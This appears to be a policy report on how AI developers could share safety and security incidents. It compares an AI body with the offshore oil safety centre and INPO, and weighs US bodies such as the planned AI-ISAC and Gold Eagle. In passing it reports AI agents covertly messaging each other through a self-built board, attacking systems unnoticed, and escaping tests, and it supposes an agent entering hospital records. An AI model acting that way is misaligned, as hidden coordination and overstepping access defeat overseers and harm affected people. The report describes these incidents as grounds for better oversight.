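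In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API director Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". API also said that companies had already acted to improve safety. API did have expertise, having written more drilling standards than anyone else in the country. But the commission had looked at more than one accident, and found that offshore workers in US waters had died at over four times the European rate between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies worked in both places.

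### The Center for Offshore Safety

In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, API created the Center for Offshore Safety within one of its own divisions. API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews anything it produces for the industry or the public. An unwelcome finding about a large oil company would therefore have to pass review by API, which lobbies on that company's behalf.

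The centre has still done useful work. API's web page *The Center for Offshore Safety* offers audit guides, examples of good practice and annual reports. The reports for 2014 to 2019 contain safety statistics and lessons from incidents that members shared in confidence. The 2019 report also includes an analysis of 47 audits of members and non-members, using data from which the regulator had removed the operators' names. *Offshore industry performance*, a post on the offshore safety blog Bud's Offshore Energy, credits the centre with strengthening companies' safety systems but criticises its voluntarily reported data as incomplete.

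Few companies have joined. As of March 2021 the centre had 18 members, two fewer than in 2016.

| Type of company | Members of the centre | Working offshore in US federal waters |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 11 | About 60 |
| Drilling contractors | 3 | 17 |
| Service companies | 4 | Not counted here |

API members that operate offshore have to join the centre, and others may. Delimatsis and colleagues mention the annual cost and the duty to give the centre safety audit results as possible obstacles. There are also more than 1,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Many are tiny, but two of the three companies most involved in the Deepwater Horizon disaster were contractors.

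The centre's influence reaches well beyond its members because, since June 2015, the regulator has required every offshore operator to have its safety system audited by a firm the centre has accredited. There were five such firms in March 2021. The regulator credited the centre with making the audits more consistent, but the rules contain no specific safeguards to keep the auditors independent of the operators they audit.

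A review of 52 audits from the third round found that every operator had a written safety programme, but half of the deficiencies arose because companies weren't carrying out their own policies. More than 60% of the deficiencies involved the same few subjects as in the previous round, such as maintaining equipment and analysing hazards. The regulator did not publish these results until 2020 and named no companies.

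In November 2013 the regulator ordered five operators to halt work because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans. It has published much less about what it does when an operator submits an audit on time but the audit shows that a platform is badly run. The agency has since been abolished in a reorganisation, according to BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), and a new body called MMA has taken over its staff and powers.

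Outside experts have continued to call for the independent institute the commission wanted. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* cited the commission's view that all companies working offshore should take part in an institute separate from API, and said the centre would be more widely recognised as a leader on safety if it were independent. A later National Academies report found that the combined changes since 2010 had lowered the industry's risk, though companies hadn't finished making them. The centre has therefore been of some use inside API, but its position there helps to explain why there is no well-known case of it penalising an oil company or publicly faulting one.

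The Forum's policy against lobbying puts it in a better position than API, though company representatives govern it too.

### Could AI developers have an INPO?

INPO's power came from several conditions that the chemical and oil industries mostly lacked. AI developers share only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong, because one accident could threaten every plant | Strong with legislators, weaker with customers |
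| Number of companies | 26 utilities in 2011 | Six Forum members and a few others |
| Insurance | The industry's insurer expected membership | No known requirement to join the Forum |
| Regulator | The NRC can shut a plant | No comparable US licence to train or test a model |

The July breach gave all the developers a reason to worry about each other, since any new law would probably apply to OpenAI's competitors too. But a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can buy a similar model from Google within days, whereas a household in Philadelphia couldn't easily leave its utility for another nuclear operator. A developer can therefore gain from a rival's accident, unless the accident is bad enough to bring new restrictions on everyone.

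Inspections would be affordable because there are so few companies. If a team of 20 spent six weeks on each of the Forum's six members every two years, as INPO does with its sites, the work would take under eight person-years annually. At a generous $1 million per person-year, that comes to $7.5 million. This is two and a half times the Forum's 2025 revenue but trivial for its members. Two years is a long time in AI, and inspecting each company every six months would cost about $30 million.

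Finding inspectors is the harder problem. INPO borrows many of its experts from other utilities, which barely compete with each other. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see things that OpenAI's managers want to hide from Anthropic, and antitrust lawyers would object to much of what the two companies could discuss. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned that oil companies might resist INPO-style inspections for fear of revealing trade secrets to each other. An AI body would need to hire most of its inspectors permanently and pay them what the developers pay, as INPO does with its technical staff. It could also borrow people from research groups such as METR.

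Insurance would probably put less pressure on AI developers than it does on nuclear operators. The oil spill commission noted that a handful of the largest oil companies could bear the cost of a major accident themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are in a similar position, so a discount on their premiums wouldn't change much. Smaller developers might care more, especially if their customers insisted on insurance, so an insurer that required inspections could do some good among them before it affected the largest companies.

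The lack of a regulator for frontier AI matters most. Without the NRC, Philadelphia Electric could have ignored Pate's letter and kept the reactors running. A developer that received the equivalent of a 5 from an AI safety institute could complain about the method and resign. Worse, the institute's existence might persuade legislators that no regulator was needed. The commission cited a warning from finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

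There is still a good case for a member-funded body in AI, because governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do. INPO showed that such a body can attract experts and let them speak plainly to a company's directors. INPO found the management failures at Peach Bottom long before the shutdown, and a similar body for AI might have noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs without passing them on. Chief executives who must explain a bad grade to their competitors may also fix problems that no law covers.

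Government could apply some pressure even without a licensing agency. The commission pointed out that oil companies drill on federal property, so the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access. Similarly, it could buy AI models only from developers that accept inspections and let the inspectors report serious problems to a public agency. A developer with large government contracts would then risk losing them if it resigned from the industry body, though one that sold mainly to consumers could still leave.

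## The planned US sharing centre for AI security

The US government has been planning a sharing centre for AI security since July 2025. There is no public sign that it has opened, and officials haven't announced who would employ its staff or pay for it. A publicly funded centre could serve people who will never belong to the Forum, and no developer could reduce its funding by resigning. But developers might share less with it than they would with the Forum.

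President Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, and CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that gets early access to some developers' models. DHS would lead, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

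A private organisation that launched in Florida in October 2025 also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the federal plan, so news about it doesn't mean the government's centre has opened.

### Whether the centre would cover accidents

Under the plan, the centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. That could cover criminals' use of AI to attack a bank, and attacks on an AI model itself, such as corrupting its training data. The description fits unintended harm from a model much less well. Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help agencies warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, none of which is an accident. Nextgov also mentioned the broader category of "incident reports tied to AI systems", but described the centre's aim as watching for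 cybersecurity threats.

The July breach would have fallen partly within this remit. Hugging Face could have asked the centre to help identify its attacker, and the centre could also have reached developers outside the Forum. OpenAI's part in the incident fits the remit less well, because its staff had no attacker to report in May, when they first noticed agents leaving each other messages. The centre might therefore learn of an accident only after it had harmed someone.

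The centre would be most useful for attacks that use AI. CNAS (March 2026), a Washington think tank, pointed to an AI-driven attack that Anthropic had detected through its own monitoring. A bank under attack sees only its own network, but the AI developer may see the same attacker preparing attacks on several other companies. The developer also has little reason to hide such an attack, because the attacker is a customer who broke its rules.

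### What has happened since February 2026

The fullest official update on the centre came on 3 February 2026 from Nick Andersen, who leads cybersecurity work at CISA, part of DHS. He told a technology industry conference that the administration was committed to supporting information sharing. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" containing several options was circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no timeline.

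Andersen didn't want to duplicate what private companies already had. He also wanted the design to be good enough that the industry wouldn't later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". By then the Forum, whose members had been sharing under their own agreement for ten months, was arguably already such a group.

Since February the administration has put its public effort into other bodies, whose jobs overlap with the centre's.

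| Body | What it handles | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI security | DHS was expected to lead | Planned since July 2025 |
| ANCHOR-CI | Advice to government on protecting infrastructure | CISA | Established July 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws in software | Treasury, with other agencies | Launched July 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | The government's dealings with AI firms and others | White House | Announced October 2026 |

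Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, comes closest to doing part of the AI-ISAC's job. Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up with AI companies and infrastructure operators, whose participation would be voluntary. It would keep them from all scanning the same software, check the flaws they found, and help distribute the patches.

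The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in mid-July, using the government's existing powers and resources. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it included developers of open models, but that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't specify which. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts told Cybersecurity Dive the programme had been oversold by the government but could help organisations decide what to fix first.

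Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the AI-ISAC. The government may have decided that Gold Eagle does enough of the same work, though nobody has announced that. Gold Eagle would be a poor substitute in a case like July's. It could have handled the flaws in JFrog's software, which JFrog was already fixing. But it could have done little with the news that OpenAI's agents had built themselves a message board, because that wasn't a flaw other developers could fix with a patch.

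By the administration's own account, its Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws was working about six weeks after the order, while the AI-ISAC has remained a plan for more than a year. Software flaws are an easier subject because companies have shared information about them for decades, but the agencies could probably have opened some version of the AI-ISAC by now if the president had set them a deadline.

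In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's engagement with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible part in it. A month later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts thought its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). This is a bad sign for the AI-ISAC, because the last official to describe its progress works for CISA.

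On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Reports from victims would be valuable, especially if the task force shares them with developers, but they wouldn't replace reports from a developer whose model has misbehaved without yet harming anyone outside the company.

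### Four possible hosts

Several people have proposed ways to organise an AI sharing body. The choice of host affects who could use it and how much power a large developer would have. Nobody has adopted rules for any of the new bodies, so most of the answers below are inferred from how each would work.

| Host | Who could join | Who could publish | Who could overrule a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
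| A new centre under DHS | Probably developers and infrastructure operators | DHS, within any promises of confidentiality | DHS could publish over its objections but probably couldn't order repairs |
| Existing ISACs | Mostly firms in each sector that pay dues | The ISAC, usually with the sender's consent | Probably nobody |
| A dedicated professional body | Organisations that qualify for a tier and pay its fee | Its own staff, if the rules let them | Its board, unless developers control it |
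| A joint body of industry and agencies | Developers, data-centre operators and security agencies | Whoever the founding agreement names | The agencies, if they have more than an advisory role |

#### A new centre under DHS

DHS could admit a school district or a small developer without asking Google's permission, and its budget wouldn't depend on Google's dues. It would also have some standing to warn the public about a named company's model. But CISA has only limited power to regulate, so a developer could ignore its advice. Executive Order 14409 doesn't change this. One section invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

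Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would strengthen CISA's position. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended this, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools. It would also settle which agency developers should call, which is less clear now than it was a year ago.

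#### Existing centres

IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own centre, argues that the government doesn't need a new body. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. An ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the other ISACs exchange warnings with it through a national council. The government can already send these ISACs any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

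Part of this is clearly right. A hospital that receives a forged email needs to know how to block it, and whether a person or a model wrote the text may hardly matter. The hospital's own ISAC can explain the risk in terms its staff understand. In the other direction, companies can voluntarily share AI-related security incidents with the government by following a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025.

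The comparison with phishing is weaker for developers. A few companies run the most capable AI models and can see how customers use them, while phishing has no equivalent group. Existing ISACs would need those companies as active members. They would also need a way to discuss models that go wrong without an attacker, since IT-ISAC's argument covers only threats from adversaries.

IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre might compete with it for members and federal attention. The Forum had the same interest when its director advised Congress to build on existing channels. Both are still right that a new centre would take time to earn companies' trust, and the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports this. The bigger drawback of using existing centres is that they would probably keep their rules. If those rules were voluntary and confidential, like FS-ISAC's, a developer would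 be unlikely to be confronted there over an accident.

#### A professional body with tiers

The July 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities* favours a dedicated professional body with tiered access and fees. Tiers make sense for AI because a frontier developer might receive a jailbreak's exact prompts, a cloud company a description of the method, and a hospital only advice on which features to switch off. Staff who specialise in AI could also judge whether an incident at one developer was likely to happen at another, which a general cybersecurity analyst might find difficult.

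The design works only if the tiers are based on what each member needs and can keep secret. If access depends mainly on the fee, the body will repeat the problems of FS-ISAC and the state and local centre, and its largest payers will again be the companies it may have to criticise. A small research group that finds jailbreaks might deserve the top tier but be unable to afford it, and charging such groups low fees would cost the body very little.

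The centre's power over a large developer would depend on its board. If frontier developers held most of the seats, they could stop professional staff from releasing a report on an accident. A majority of independent directors could let staff publish, but the centre would still need the developer's evidence. A contract could require members to hand over records after a serious incident, though some developers might then refuse to join.

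#### A joint body

*AI Integrity*, the June 2026 proposal, would bring together developers, data-centre operators and security agencies. This would include companies that can sometimes see what a developer has missed. A data-centre operator, for example, might notice a model's traffic going somewhere unexpected, or someone copying a very large file that could be the model itself. In July OpenAI overlooked its agents' attack for days, so having another company monitor the network could have helped a lot.

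However, the data centre operators would be less independent of the developers than they look. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Forum members and also run some of the world's largest data centres. They could hold seats as both kinds of company, and other operators might hesitate to embarrass a developer that rents much of their computing power. Security agencies would be harder to intimidate, but they tend to classify information and may care more about foreign spies than about a chatbot that gives a clinic bad advice. Unless the body also admitted deployers and independent researchers, no member would represent the people most likely to be hurt.

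### The legal exposure that discourages companies from talking

If a developer told DHS in a letter that one of its agents had got into a hospital's records during a test, the hospital's lawyers could demand the letter in a lawsuit, and a journalist could request it under freedom-of-information law. A prosecutor might also take an interest, because Executive Order 14409 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ AI agents to take data for unlawful purposes. An accidental intrusion probably wouldn't qualify, since these crimes generally require intent, but the developer's lawyers would want to be sure before anyone sent the letter.

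Infrastructure companies have been making a similar complaint about ANCHOR-CI, the advisory councils that DHS created in 2026 to replace the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Companies and agencies had met through CIPAC since 2006. After DHS abolished it in March 2025, some sectors stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government. Smart Cities Dive reported that the new councils lack CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. In January, an American Public Power Association official had told Congress that the protections were critical to open dialogue, according to CyberScoop.

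The DHS notice that created ANCHOR-CI, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils*, appeared in the Federal Register on 1 July 2026. It exempts the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to the text quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The Act normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and keep public records. CIPAC had the same exemption, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

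It is harder to tell what companies have lost. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. But CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2022) made the council's activities subject to all the laws that govern federal operations, which doesn't sound like a general immunity. Companies may have felt safe partly out of custom and partly because they met in private. That privacy was limited, though. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee pointed out that the exemption for meetings never protected records from freedom-of-information requests.

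The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies clearer protection when they share cyber threat information, and limits how regulators can use it. But Congress has been renewing the act through short extensions. One ran only to 30 January 2026, and the House then backed another to 30 September, according to FDD (2026), a think tank. By mid-November the act was close to expiring again. A developer considering a long-term sharing agreement can't rely on a law that is renewed for a few months at a time. It is also doubtful that the act covers AI-specific attacks, according to *AI Integrity*, and an accident with no attacker would fit it even less well.

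### Whether developers would trust a government host

Public money would most benefit people whom developers have little reason to help. A rural hospital could receive warnings for free, and a researcher who found a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could report it in one place. The centre could also combine reports that are currently kept separate. If three banks and a water company reported similar AI-driven attacks, an analyst might notice that all four came from the same customer of one developer. Such a service can shrink suddenly, as the Multi-State ISAC did when it lost federal money, so Congress would need to fund the centre for several years at once.

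Developers' worry that regulators will use the information they volunteer is reasonable, although the Forum has expressed it more openly than individual companies have. At the November meeting, the same task force discussed how to gather more reports of attacks and what standards to set for developers. An official who hears about a failure can't forget it when drafting a standard.

Some of the feared harm would be good for the public. If several developers admit that their agents have escaped from tests, the government ought to consider requiring safer tests. Candour would suffer more if the government used a company's honest report to punish it while quieter rivals escaped attention. A rule could let officials use the reports to write general standards but not to penalise the sender, unless it had concealed the incident or deliberately broken the law. Victims would still need to be able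 to sue over harm from the incident using other evidence.

A separate danger is that membership could depend on political favour. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA approves the councils, their leaders and their members, whereas industry largely ran the old councils itself, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains. CISA's director can also remove a member. None of the industry bodies gives an outsider that much power over its largest companies. A director could use it against a developer that kept hiding accidents, but could equally use it against one that had annoyed the president. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that consistent processes should keep membership from depending on the favour of an agency or administration. An AI-ISAC would need the same safeguard, probably with written reasons for any removal and a right of appeal.

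A government host looks like a good choice for reports of attacks but a doubtful one for reports of accidents. Developers lose little by reporting a criminal customer, and thousands of organisations could use the warning. They lose much more by reporting their own mistakes, so they would stop reporting those first if they distrusted the host. CAISI might be a better place than DHS to send accident reports, because DHS contains law-enforcement agencies, while CAISI isn't a regulator and already handles some developers' unreleased models. CAISI could pass the technical lessons to DHS for wider distribution without naming the company, though officials might sometimes guess which company it was.
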